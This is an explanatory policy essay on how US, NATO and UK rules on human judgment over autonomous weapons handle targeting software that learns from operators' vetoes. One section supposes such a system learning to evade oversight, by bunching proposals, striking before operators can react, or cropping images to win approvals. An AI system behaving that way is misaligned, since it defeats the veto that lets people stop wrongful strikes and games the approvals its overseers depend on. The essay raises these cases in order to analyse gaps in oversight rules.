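# Human-judgment rules for autonomous weapons and systems that learn

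## Human control of weapons and how a weapon's software can change

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has protected US Navy ships since 1980, works this way when a sailor switches it to automatic mode. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Most of today's precision-guided weapons are semi-autonomous. Government rules for such weapons require a person to exercise judgment, or keep control, over the use of force. That person relies on test and evaluation, the trials before and after fielding that show how a weapon performs. If the weapon's software learns, the weapon that a commander sends out may no longer behave as it did in the trials.

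### The rules and whom they bind

The United States has the most detailed rules. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, governs how the US military designs, tests, approves and uses autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It binds only the department's own bodies, such as the armed services and the combatant commands.

In 2021, the members of NATO endorsed six principles for the responsible use of AI in defence: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. NATO and its member states have committed to these principles as a common baseline, but the principles do not have the force of a treaty.

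According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), states have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014, and in a formal Group of Governmental Experts since 2017. The Convention is a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The talks run by consensus and are not binding by themselves, and a new treaty rule would bind only the states that accepted it.

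In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the head of the department, now also called the Department of War, ninety days to update the American directive, with a review every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, but no updated text appears to be public, so the January 2023 version is still the one to read.

### In, on and out of the loop

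Outside the Pentagon, people usually classify these weapons by whether a human is in, on or out of the decision "loop". With a human in the loop, the weapon needs a person's approval before each use of force. With a human on the loop, the weapon acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody intervenes after activation. The Congressional Research Service describes the directive's semi-autonomous weapons as having a human in the loop, its "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons as having one on the loop, and its other autonomous weapons as having the human out of the loop. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) offers a similar mapping for the first two categories and describes the match as rough.

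A "fire and forget" missile shows how rough this mapping is. It counts as semi-autonomous because a person picked the target, so the mapping puts a human in the loop, even though the person who fired it may have no way to call it back. The Altius, a drone from the American firm Anduril, is also hard to classify. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop", and it can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. But according to Just Security's account of a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, the operator still makes the final decision on each target, which puts the human in the loop. The label therefore describes the rules for using a weapon as much as the weapon itself, and those rules can change while the code stays the same.

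The US directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase "human in the loop" appears nowhere in the directive. Michael Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the text, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that the omission was intentional.

Horowitz objects to the term "the loop" because it has two meanings. A person is always in the loop at the operational level, where a commander authorises the use of force and approves the mission, but there may be nobody in it at the tactical level, that of the single weapon. Horowitz imagines a missile with an AI-enabled seeker, fired in an air battle where communications have failed. A commander has authorised force and an operator has launched the missile, but its vision algorithm then finds the target and nobody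 can overrule it. Horowitz considers this enough to satisfy the requirement of human judgment. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the government's statement of nuclear policy, commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear use.

Even officers have misunderstood whether the directive requires a human in the loop. Gregory Allen's 2022 paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, discusses the earlier version of the directive. It quotes an army colonel who worked on defences against drones and believed that existing policy gave the army no authority to take the human out of the loop. Allen says the colonel was "simply wrong" and that the misunderstanding reached up to a four-star general. An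 article from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, part of the US National Defense University, makes the same mistake, citing the directive as a mandate for human involvement in every operational engagement by AI-based systems.

The directive calls for an "appropriate" level of human judgment about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but it does not require manual control. A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, describes "appropriate" as a flexible term, with no single level of judgment that fits every weapon and setting. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, objects that neither version of the directive makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides.

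This flexibility lets a commander exercise judgment by authorising a learning weapon in advance, but the commander must then rely on a forecast of what the weapon will do, based largely on testing. The longer before firing the human decision is made, the more it depends on that forecast. An operator who approves every shot can catch some of the forecast's errors, but each refusal is also data that the system might learn from.

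### A system that proposes vehicles

Suppose a system watches an area through the cameras of several drones and proposes vehicles as targets on an operator's screen. The operator approves or vetoes each proposal, and the system strikes only the vehicles the operator has approved. Under the directive, this is a semi-autonomous weapon system, and in popular speech it has a human in the loop. To veto is to refuse a proposed engagement or to stop one under way.

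The software that picks out the vehicles may run at a command post, rather than on the drones, and direct them all. In CSIS's 2026 paper *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that people still read the directive's definitions with the drone or munition in mind, and that software able to select and engage targets without an operator should itself count as an autonomous weapon system. The operator in the example still decides, so the software would not be autonomous under their definition. Their focus on software is still useful, because any learning takes place in the targeting software. "The system" here means the software and drones together.

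Suppose the software gives every vehicle a score, f(x; θ, m), and proposes the vehicle when the score passes a threshold. Here x is what the cameras show, and θ (theta) is the model's parameters, the numbers set in training. The third term, m, is anything the system has stored since it entered service, such as a log of earlier proposals and the operator's answers. In a frozen model, θ stays fixed while the system is in use, but the system's behaviour can still change.

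### Four ways behaviour can change after approval

**Retraining.** People update the model on new data and release a new version, replacing θ with a new set of parameters. Allen explains that they have to do this because a model reflects the data it was trained on, and can perform worse when conditions in the field change. For the vehicle system, the new data might include footage from another front and the operators' vetoes, which are examples of vehicles that the software should not have proposed. Each new model has a version number, a date and somebody who decided to release it, so testers have an obvious point at which to test it.

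**Continual learning.** The system updates its own parameters while in use. A simple form of it works as follows. After each proposal the software compares its score with the operator's answer, v, and moves the parameters a small step in the direction that would have predicted the answer better:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old; x, v)

Here L measures the error in the prediction, ∇L is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and η sets the size of the step. One veto changes very little, but the changes add up, so two systems that were identical when they entered service may behave differently after a season with different operators. These changes have no release date, and nobody can restore the version that passed its trials unless someone has kept a copy of the original parameters.

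**Stored memory or context.** The parameters θ stay fixed while the stored memory m grows. The software might consult its log before it scores a new vehicle, or give the log to the model as context, the material a model receives with each task. If the log shows that the operator rejected several pickup trucks near a market, the next pickup near a market gets a lower score, even though θ is unchanged. An inspector who compared the parameters in the field with those in the test laboratory would find no difference and might well report that nothing had changed. Someone who knew about the memory could undo the adaptation by clearing it.

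**A changed environment.** The function, parameters and memory stay the same, but the input x changes. Snow falls, the enemy alters the look of its trucks, or civilians start to drive a model that only the army used before. The environment can also change just after an operator has made a decision, even though the software is the same as it was at launch. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks, spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to seek cover, and it is uncertain whether the operator's choice of target still covers a lone tank in the area.

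One of these changes can lead to another. For example, a log that serves as memory today may become training data for the next release. Adaptation to vetoes is any change in a system's behaviour caused by past vetoes, whether or not anyone intended it. It can arise through retraining, continual learning or stored memory. An outside observer may mistake a change in the environment for adaptation. If the operator of the vehicle system vetoes less often this month than last, the software may have adapted, or there may be fewer civilians on the roads.

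### What a system might learn from a veto

In the example, a veto is recorded only as a "no", without a reason. The operator may have seen a school bus where the software identified a troop carrier, or a real troop carrier parked too close to a clinic. The operator may also have decided that a lawful target was not worth the munition, or that the image was too blurred to judge. The record is the same in every case, so a system that adapts to such records could learn quite different lessons from them.

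The software might learn what the commander wants. After the commander vetoes enough targets near clinics, the software gives low scores to vehicles near clinics, because being close to a clinic is a reason to hold fire. Anyone who builds a system to learn from vetoes presumably hopes it will learn this.

The software might learn what operators approve. The update rule above has this effect because L measures only how well the software predicts the operator's answer. When operators judge well and have time to look, their approvals are a good guide to what the commander wants. But approvals also depend on things unrelated to whether a strike is right. An operator near the end of a shift may approve more proposals. An operator may also approve a strike because a tightly cropped image leaves out a nearby clinic. If the software controls the crop and its designers reward it for approvals, tight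 crops will become more common, even though nobody intended this and the software has no concept of a clinic.

The system might also learn to avoid being stopped. If the designers reward completed strikes, each veto reduces the system's reward, so training reinforces any behaviour that gives the operator fewer chances to refuse. The system might propose strikes in bunches, or at the last moment before a vehicle drives out of range. In an on-the-loop version, which strikes unless the operator intervenes, the software might learn to choose engagements that end before anyone can react. This can happen without a motive or a plan, as long as vetoes reduce the reward and the system is capable of some behaviour that makes them rarer.

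When a system learns from vetoes, the only clearly welcome result is that it learns what the commander wants. Learning what gets approved is useful up to a point, because it spares the operator hopeless proposals, but harmful beyond that. Learning to avoid being stopped defeats the purpose of the veto. All three can reduce the number of vetoes, so a supervisor cannot tell from a falling number alone which of them has happened.

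### The question to put to each text

A clause assumes that the system in use is the one that was tested if people could follow it to the letter while the weapon's behaviour moved away from the test results. The US directive's requirement that commanders use a weapon in a manner consistent with its testing may be such a clause, because a commander could keep to every procedure from the trials even though the system no longer responds to them in the same way. A duty to watch outcomes and correct them deals with this change better, because it applies to the weapon's current behaviour. The White House memorandum defines "controllability" in roughly the same terms as that duty.

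Many clauses fall between the two, and these can be checked against the four kinds of change. For example, a rule might require testers to examine any change to a weapon. Retraining triggers this rule because someone has knowingly made a change. Under continual learning, the rule requires either a test after every update, which no test range could provide, or an agreed point at which small updates add up to a change. With stored memory, whether the rule applies depends on whether the log counts as part of the weapon. If only the surroundings have changed, the rule doesn't apply unless it mentions them.

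## The view that the US directive already covers systems that learn

In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Horowitz says the drafters of the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 meant it to adapt to new technologies. If they succeeded, a weapon that learns from its operators needs no rule of its own, because the general duties to test, monitor and review weapons already apply to it. The directive's text gives this view considerable support, but that support is weakest for the weapons whose operators issue the most vetoes.

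### Which version is in force

The White House's deadline for an updated directive passed on 3 September 2026, and no new text was public by early December. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, described the department's plans for a new drone command on 2 December and did not mention a revised directive. That is only weak evidence that no revision exists, because it is a single article and the department could have finished a revision without releasing it. The latest public version is dated 25 January 2023.

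Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, said in Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* that ninety days was enough for modest changes but too short for a proper overhaul. If a new version of the directive appears, the first parts to check are Section 3, on testing, and paragraph 1.2.d, which lists the weapons that need no senior review.

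### What the 2023 text requires

Section 3 of the Department of Defense directive applies to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, however the department buys it. Trials must include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that nobody planned and that appears only when the system runs. A habit learned from vetoes would be an example, and testers could look for one by feeding the vehicle system a simulated season of vetoes and seeing what it learned.

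After initial operational test and evaluation, the first full trial under realistic conditions, "any further changes to the system" must go through appropriate testing. Testers must identify any new operating states and "other relevant changes". The service that owns the weapon must also arrange monitoring to show when a change in the system's design or surroundings requires more tests.

Many autonomous weapons need senior review as well. Two under secretaries of defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding. A later version needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets "substantially differ" so that it falls outside what they approved. Before fielding, the reviewers also check that somebody is monitoring for changes in "operational environment, data inputs, and use".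 An operator's veto is a data input, so this clause comes closest to describing a system that learns from its operators.

The directive also applies the department's 2020 AI principles to both kinds of weapon. The principles call for testing throughout a system's life and for the ability to switch off a system that starts to behave in unintended ways.

These clauses handle retraining well. A new release is clearly a further change, so it goes back to the testers, and a big enough change in an autonomous weapon goes back to the senior reviewers. If only the surroundings change, the monitoring duty applies. For continual learning and stored memory, the argument rests mostly on reading "any" change to the system to include changes made by the software itself as well as those made by a programmer.

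The Congressional Research Service takes a similar view. Its primer gives machine learning as an example of something that could change a weapon's operating state, which would require testing the weapon again. The service advises Congress and cannot bind the Pentagon, but this is the clearest official statement that the directive covers learning.

### What the department changed in 2023

Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon office responsible for the current directive, told reporters at its release that it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense. That is fair for the policy as a whole, but the directive differs from the 2012 version on several points that matter for learning systems.

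| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent behaviour | Testers analyse behaviour that results from complex operating environments | Testers analyse it whatever its cause |
| Software changes after initial operational testing | A regression test is mandatory | Testers use the "best-available" means and methods |
| New operating states | Each one must undergo integrated testing | Each one gets "appropriate and tailored" testing, as the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation directs |
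| Monitoring to show when a fielded weapon needs more tests | No such duty | Required |
| Changed algorithms in an approved weapon | No specific trigger for a new senior review | New senior review if they "substantially differ" |
| Waiver for urgent need | Cannot cover the legal review | No stated exception for the legal review |

The 2023 text therefore covers more kinds of change but leaves officials more choice about how to respond. For example, it no longer requires a regression test, which repeats earlier tests after a change to check that nothing that used to work has broken. For the vehicle system, testers might run the same five hundred video clips through the software after every update. The test would catch the software proposing a school bus that it had once rejected. The 2023 wording still allows such a test, as well as better ones, since fixed clips cannot show how the software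 behaves with a live operator.

Much now depends on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon's chief tester of weapons under realistic conditions. The clause on further changes opens with "as directed by the DOT&E", and a lawyer could argue about whether this applies only to collecting data or also to testing. Another paragraph, which lacks that phrase, orders the armed services to test any changes, so the basic duty to test probably stands and the Director decides how much is required. The office will need staff for this, but Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that this year's Pentagon budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

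### When learning creates a new operating state

The directive defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". It also refers to a state transition matrix, a table showing which states can follow which. Both ideas suit machinery with a few distinct modes. Suppose the vehicle system has four modes: standby, searching, awaiting the operator's answer, and striking. In its matrix, a 1 means the system can go from the state on the left to the state at the top, or stay in that state if the two are the same, and a 0 means it cannot.

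| From / to | Standby | Searching | Awaiting answer | Striking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standby | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Searching | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Awaiting answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Striking | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The 0 where "searching" meets "striking" is a safety rule: the system cannot strike a vehicle without first proposing it to the operator. If a faulty software patch turned that 0 into a 1, testers could find the error, and under the directive the whole system might have to repeat its operational tests. This retesting requirement is sensible for conventional control software.

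Suppose the system learns from vetoes until it no longer proposes pickup trucks near the market but has begun to propose buses. It still searches, proposes and waits, and every entry in the matrix is the same as before. Learning has changed which vehicles move the system from searching to awaiting an answer, but that depends on the scoring function f(x; θ, m), which the matrix leaves out. If the operating states are the four modes, learning never creates a new one, so the duty to test new states never applies.

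Replacing the ones and zeros with probabilities would not help much, because the chance that the system moves from searching to awaiting an answer depends on what its cameras show. A single probability for that step would average over clinics, markets and columns of tanks, and could stay the same even if the system completely changed which of them it chose.

The definition also allows the opposite reading, in which every update to the model's parameters, θ, creates a new operating state. The parameters form a vector, and they reflect the status of the system. On this reading, a system that updates itself after each of two hundred answers a day would enter two hundred new states a day, and each would need to be tested. The matrix would also be too large to write down, because it would need a row and a column for every possible state. Even a small model with one million parameters, each of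 which can take 256 values, has 256^1,000,000 possible states, a number with about 2.4 million digits.

So the Congressional Research Service's reading does not fully settle when a weapon that learns must be retested. Retesting is required if learning changes the weapon's operating state, but whether it does depends on how the testers define that state.

A workable reading lies between these extremes. The Director could declare that a weapon has entered a new state when its measured behaviour changes by more than an agreed amount, for example when its answers on a fixed set of scenes differ too much from those in its trials. The directive permits this, since testers must look for other relevant changes as well as new states. But it sets no amount and does not require the Director to choose one, so a programme manager could adopt the table of four modes and still comply with the text.

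### Learning as part of the approved design

Several other clauses apply only when a weapon departs from its approved design, and learning is part of that design for a weapon that updates itself. The general monitoring duty in Section 3 concerns changes to "the system design or operational environment". After a season of vetoes, the vehicle system still has its original update rule, and the roads it watches may be the same. On a strict reading, neither the design nor the environment has changed, although the system now proposes different vehicles.

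The same difficulty affects senior review. If the reviewers approved a weapon that updates itself, whatever it learns later arguably falls within what they approved. The directive doesn't define "system algorithms," so the phrase could mean the learning rule, which stays fixed, or the trained model, which changes. Senior review also takes place before development and again before fielding, so a weapon that drifts in service is already past both points. Reviewers can hold back a retrained model until they approve it, but a weapon that learns continually has no separate release to hold back.

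Retesting is also limited by its purpose. Under Section 3, testers check after a change that "critical safety features have not been degraded". The directive does not define these features either. If they are features like the abort button and the limits on where the weapon may fly, a system can learn a great deal from vetoes without degrading any of them. It might still change which vehicles it shows the operator, or give the operator less time to look at them. Retesting would cover such changes if the department counted an operator's chance to make an informed refusal as a critical safety feature. That would be a reasonable interpretation, but the text does not require it.

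The directive's wording suggests that the drafters expected people to make the changes. The word "adaptive" describes only adversaries, and "machine learning" does not appear. Testers must confirm that a weapon's algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", and senior reviewers must check that this can happen fast enough to correct unintended behaviour found in service. Both clauses describe retraining, in which people notice a fault, fix the model and send out a new version.

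A defender of the directive can fairly reply that rules often apply to things their drafters never imagined, and that "any further changes" is very broad wording. That reply is right about the duty to test, but the duty is hard to carry out because testers cannot test a change they do not know about. When a system updates itself, they find out only if someone is measuring its behaviour, and for most systems with routine vetoes the directive does not specify what to measure.

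### Weapons that need no senior review

Paragraph 1.2.d exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review, provided they are not intended to work autonomously in any mode. The definition is broad. A semi-autonomous weapon's software may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, prioritize selected targets and decide when to fire, as long as the operator keeps control over the choice of targets.

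The vehicle system fits that description exactly. Its operator decides on every target, so three senior officials never examine it, even if the software learns from each decision which vehicles to propose next. The official who classifies the weapon should record before development, and again before fielding, that it qualifies for the exemption. After that, the clauses most useful for a learning weapon no longer apply, including those that require monitoring of data inputs and use, proof that people can reprogram the weapon quickly, and a new review when algorithms differ substantially. The ordinary testing duties in Section 3 remain, as do the difficulties over operating states and design.

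The department also exempts some autonomous weapons from senior review. An operator-supervised weapon can fire by itself while a person watches and can stop it. It is exempt if it defends a base, ship or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks and engages only materiel (equipment, not people). The 2023 text extended this exemption to the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The operator of an exempt weapon vetoes an engagement by stopping it. Operator-supervised weapons that seek out targets offensively need senior review, as do fully autonomous weapons, though a fully autonomous weapon may well have no operator who can veto anything.

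The exemption assumes that a person who approves each target is the main safeguard, so the software that proposes targets needs less scrutiny. That is reasonable for software that does not change during use. But the exemption does not account for software that adapts to the person, whose approval is then no longer an independent check on it. The 2012 version also required that, if communications failed, semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not choose and engage targets that an operator had not already selected. The current text has no matching sentence, though a weapon intended to choose and engage such targets would count as autonomous anyway.

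Combatant commanders, who run US operations in each region, must make sure that nobody, without approval, uses or modifies an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption. If crews began to treat the vehicle system's proposals as orders, a commander might have to ask whether the operator still selected the targets. The directive has no test for this, and a unit under pressure has little reason to raise the question.

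### Software that is not a weapon

The directive does not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", nor to cyber capabilities or unarmed platforms. An army could buy the parts of the vehicle system separately, as ordinary armed drones with human pilots and an intelligence tool that sends the pilots a list of vehicles. The operators would issue the same vetoes and the software could learn the same lessons. But the software might no longer count as part of a weapon system, and then even the directive's testing duties would not apply to it.

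General-purpose AI raises the same problem in current operations. NOTUS reports that advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude can help troops identify likely targets, and that Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate a thousand attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran. NOTUS also writes that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific tests for it. This is probably right about a model that planners consult at headquarters, but it is too strong for AI inside a weapon, which Section 3 does address. Some rules still apply to models used at headquarters. According to LawAI, the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it already uses.

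The CSIS proposal by Bondar and Mande would narrow this gap by counting targeting software as a weapon system in its own right. An update to the software would then be an update to a weapon, so the duty to test further changes would apply.

This would do less for software whose proposals a person approves. Under the wider definition, the separate targeting tool might count as a weapon system, but it would be semi-autonomous and so still exempt from senior review. Closing both gaps would also require changing paragraph 1.2.d, for instance so that a semi-autonomous weapon loses its exemption if its targeting software changes in response to its operators. Just Security calls for an update to the existing definitions instead of an overhaul, and such a rule would fit that approach.

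### The waiver for urgent need

In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive senior review if any one of the officials who conduct it requests a waiver. The 2012 version excluded the legal review from the waiver, but the 2023 version does not state that exclusion. The change may matter less than it seems, because a separate paragraph, which the waiver does not mention, still requires the armed services to conduct legal reviews when they buy or modify such a weapon. The testing duties in Section 3 also still apply, because the waiver covers only the requirements of senior review.

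The waiver removes the senior officials' check that somebody is monitoring data inputs and use, which is one of the most useful protections for a weapon that learns. A waiver is most likely in wartime, when operators make more decisions and a learning system has more to learn from. The directive sets no time limit on waivers, but last year's defence act requires the Pentagon to report each one to the congressional defence committees, with the reasons for it and its expected duration, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

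### How officials and drafters answer

Horowitz relies on more than the directive's wording. He told NOTUS that he was not especially concerned about a revision, because he trusts the military to prioritize reliability in the weapons it uses. Commanders have good reason to avoid weapons that surprise them, but this incentive works best against faults that users can see. A system that learns what its operators tend to approve will seem more reliable to them even if its proposals have not improved. Horowitz also wants Congress to write humans' central role into law, so he evidently does not think the directive should stand alone.

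A defence official gave NOTUS a different answer, saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive does not require this. The official added that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool lies with the operator and the chain of command, not the software. Assigning responsibility this way lets a court or a superior officer know whom to hold to account, but it doesn't help the operator tell whether the software still behaves as it did in its trials.

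Shanahan, who thinks speed is good, is more willing to criticise the directive. The current version came out shortly after the release of ChatGPT, and he told Breaking Defense that it could use an update to cover newer technology. He also warned that "speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen". Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, told NOTUS that a new policy might be out of date six months later.

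Some Democrats worry more about losing the protections that exist. A week after the White House memorandum, Gallego (2026), a senator from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary to ask about the dangers of a hurried revision, such as compressed testing or limits on commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. Senator Gallego's office listed six questions, with answers due by 26 June. Gallego treats the 2023 text as worth keeping, and its provisions on testing are. Making retesting optional in order to speed it up would add new gaps without closing the present ones.

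The White House memorandum offers some better support for this view. It requires the updated directive to be consistent with a policy that all AI in national security should be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed", and steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour "to pursue a given set of objectives".

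The definitions of controllability and steerability both suit a learning weapon better than the idea of an operating state does. Controllability depends on outcomes, so it applies whether a bad result came from a new release, a stored log or a parameter update. If the vehicle system begins to propose buses, someone should notice and correct it. Steerability concerns the difference between learning what the commander wants and learning what operators approve. A system that drifts towards whatever a tired operator will approve is no longer pursuing its commanders' objectives, even though nobody has broken into it or rewritten its code. The policy also applies to targeting software that is not a weapon, because it covers all AI in national security.

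However, the memorandum states these only as aims. It does not require anyone to measure controllability or steerability in a particular weapon, although it separately orders standard test methods for AI. Its one rule about modification requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "materially modify" a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This rule would cover a vendor that changed the vehicle system's model overnight, but not software that changed itself overnight with the same result.

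### What the Senate would add

The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed putting much of the directive into law. Its draft of the defence act for fiscal year 2027, finished on 10 June, would require "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to Liang, weapons would have to let operators supervise them and intervene, give the people in control adequate monitoring data, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The committee would also set up a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

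The records and the repository would help most with adaptation. If the vehicle system stored what it proposed, why, and how the operator answered, investigators could compare one season with the next and see whether its proposals had changed. The repository would be more useful if it also counted some vetoes. An operator who rejects the software's proposal to strike a school bus has prevented a disaster, and it seems fair to call that a "near miss." If the Pentagon read the term more narrowly, as a weapon that almost fired when it should not have, it would not record the incident, because the veto worked.

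The draft would also write the 2023 directive's review process into law. If Congress copied the exemptions along with the process, semi-autonomous weapons that learn would be legally exempt from senior review, and a later defence secretary could not fix this by signing a new directive. The Senate goes further than the directive on planning software. NOTUS reports that the bill would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment, whether or not the AI is part of a weapon.

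A separate Senate bill, S. 4682, has similar clauses on supervision and intervention, but their wording leaves a lot of room for interpretation. In the text published by the U.S. Congress, the duties apply "to the maximum extent practicable", and operators must be able to intervene "when appropriate given system design". A designer whose weapon acts too fast for anyone to stop it could argue that intervention was not appropriate to the design. Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026) on 8 June. It is broader in that it proposes design and safety requirements for semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones, so it would cover the weapons whose operators refuse targets every day.

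None of this was law in early December, when Congress was still working on the annual defence bill. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records that an attempt to open debate on the Senate's bill failed on 14 July, when it received 50 votes to 46 but needed 60. Supporters moved to take the bill up again on 27 July. According to Liang, the House committee's version would require the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive, but leaves more of the detail to the department.

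## The view that NATO's general principles are enough

The American directive requires specific tests and approvals for specific weapons. NATO's rules on military AI are six short principles, none of which mentions software that learns. People who think the principles are enough see that generality as a strength. They argue that a duty to keep AI reliable and under control applies whether or not a weapon keeps learning, and that each member can work out the details for its own forces.

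### What the six principles ask

NATO's 2021 strategy commits the alliance and its members to following the principles throughout the life of the AI they develop or consider deploying. Lawfulness means developing and using AI in line with national and international law, including the law of armed conflict. Responsibility and accountability requires "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. Explainability and traceability means people can understand a system well enough and review how its makers built it. Bias mitigation requires active steps against unintended bias in AI and its data. A log of vetoes from exhausted operators is a biased data set in the ordinary sense, although the strategy explains bias in terms of traits such as gender and ethnicity.

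Reliability matters more for a weapon that learns. Every AI application must have "explicit, well-defined use cases", and its safety, security and robustness must be tested within those uses "across their entire life cycle". A use case for the vehicle system might be to propose military vehicles on rural roads, by day, to an operator who has at least thirty seconds to look at each one. If an army moved the system to a city, it would be outside its use case and the earlier test results would no longer count. The use-case requirement covers learning less well, because a system can change a great deal while doing the same job in the same place. Requiring tests across the "entire life cycle" helps, because an army then can't rely on a single test before fielding.

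Governability requires that AI serve its intended functions and allow appropriate interaction between people and machines. People must be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. The Pentagon's principles contain a similar provision. Governability, like controllability in the White House memorandum, applies to a system's behaviour whatever its cause, so it covers learned faults as well as programmed ones.

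In 2022, NATO's plan for autonomous systems applied all six principles to any such system that uses AI. The revised strategy of July 2024, partly a response to generative AI, left them unchanged. According to NATO's *Innovation and technology* (2026), a page updated on 30 November, the 2021 and 2024 strategies are still current.

### The case for principles

The principles cover more than the American directive. They apply "across all types of AI applications", so an army cannot avoid them by buying its targeting software separately from its drones. They have no exemption for weapons whose operator approves every target, and they can be applied without defining a new operating state. An official checking the vehicle system against the governability principle would ask whether people can see what the system is doing and stop it.

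The principles also keep responsibility with people. If the system learns to show misleading pictures and an operator approves a strike on a bus, nobody in the chain of command can escape responsibility by saying that the software taught itself. That gives commanders and developers a reason to look for drift before it harms anyone, but it doesn't give them a way to find it.

There is also a practical argument that NATO's members have different laws, weapons and budgets, and would struggle to agree on a common schedule of tests. The strategy treats the principles as a baseline for more detailed practices and does not change members' existing obligations. In the Philippine News Agency's *NATO's AI strategy focuses on responsible use*, Nikos Loutas, NATO's head of data and AI policy, says the alliance set up a review board to ensure the principles are not just theoretical.

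Research for NATO gives this approach some support. Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI* describes a study by the alliance's Science and Technology Organization. The study found broad agreement that "meaningful human control" is necessary, but differing views on what it involves in practice. The researchers regard control as part of a complex system of people and technology, not as a simple attribute. If they are right, no single technical rule could guarantee it, and a broad principle may be a sensible place to start.

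### How Britain deals with systems that learn

Britain's rules help show whether NATO members turn principles into firmer rules. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, covers the ministry's AI, from weapons to personnel software, with exceptions such as low-risk office tools. It implements five British principles from 2022, which the ministry describes as closely aligned with NATO's. The policy uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommended good practice.

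Unlike the American directive, JSP 936 explicitly refers to systems that learn in service. Its description of autonomous systems includes some that can change their own actions without human intervention, and it mentions online learning, another name for continual learning. Where a system's requirements include the expectation that its AI will change in place, JSP 936 recommends that planning cover how this "will be controlled and assured for continuing confidence". A later paragraph, on AI "intended for modification", requires procedures that ensure the continued assurance of acceptable behaviour, and recommends that these include steps to understand and manage changes in risk.

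The main British provisions match the four kinds of change quite well:

| Kind of change | What JSP 936 asks for | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Tests of both existing and new behaviour after an update | Must |
| Continual learning | A plan for controlling and assuring the learning | Should |
| Continual learning | Procedures for continued assurance of acceptable behaviour | Must |
| Stored memory | Configuration management of all data that influences the AI's output | Must |
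| Changed environment | Monitoring to check that the system is still within its approved operating conditions | Must |

Tests after an update must look for "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses old skills as it learns new ones, and for model drift. The rule applies where AI is updated, "for example through exposure to new training data". A veto that the software learns from is arguably new training data, so the rule seems to cover continual learning. But that reading raises the same problem as the American duty to test changes, because the policy does not specify how many updates can occur before testing is due.

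The rule on configuration management in JSP 936, which requires a controlled record of the versions in use, counts "all relevant data" as part of the software. A log of vetoes that lowers the score of pickup trucks is therefore part of the software, and somebody must keep track of it. The American text leaves this point open.

Another paragraph nearly covers systems that adapt to vetoes. Where humans and AI train together and learn from each other, the ministry requires assurance of each team's overall behaviour, case by case. The paragraph concerns training, not operations, but the same reasoning applies in the field. Two vehicle systems that have learned from different crews are different systems, so good results with one crew are little evidence of how the other crew's system will perform.

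The ministry must also monitor AI performance at "an appropriate rate" and take an operational system out of use if its behaviour is outside acceptable bounds. The policy lists adaptive behaviour as one thing that makes AI hard to assure, and forbids the use of AI where such problems present too much risk. The people responsible for each project decide what level of risk is acceptable.

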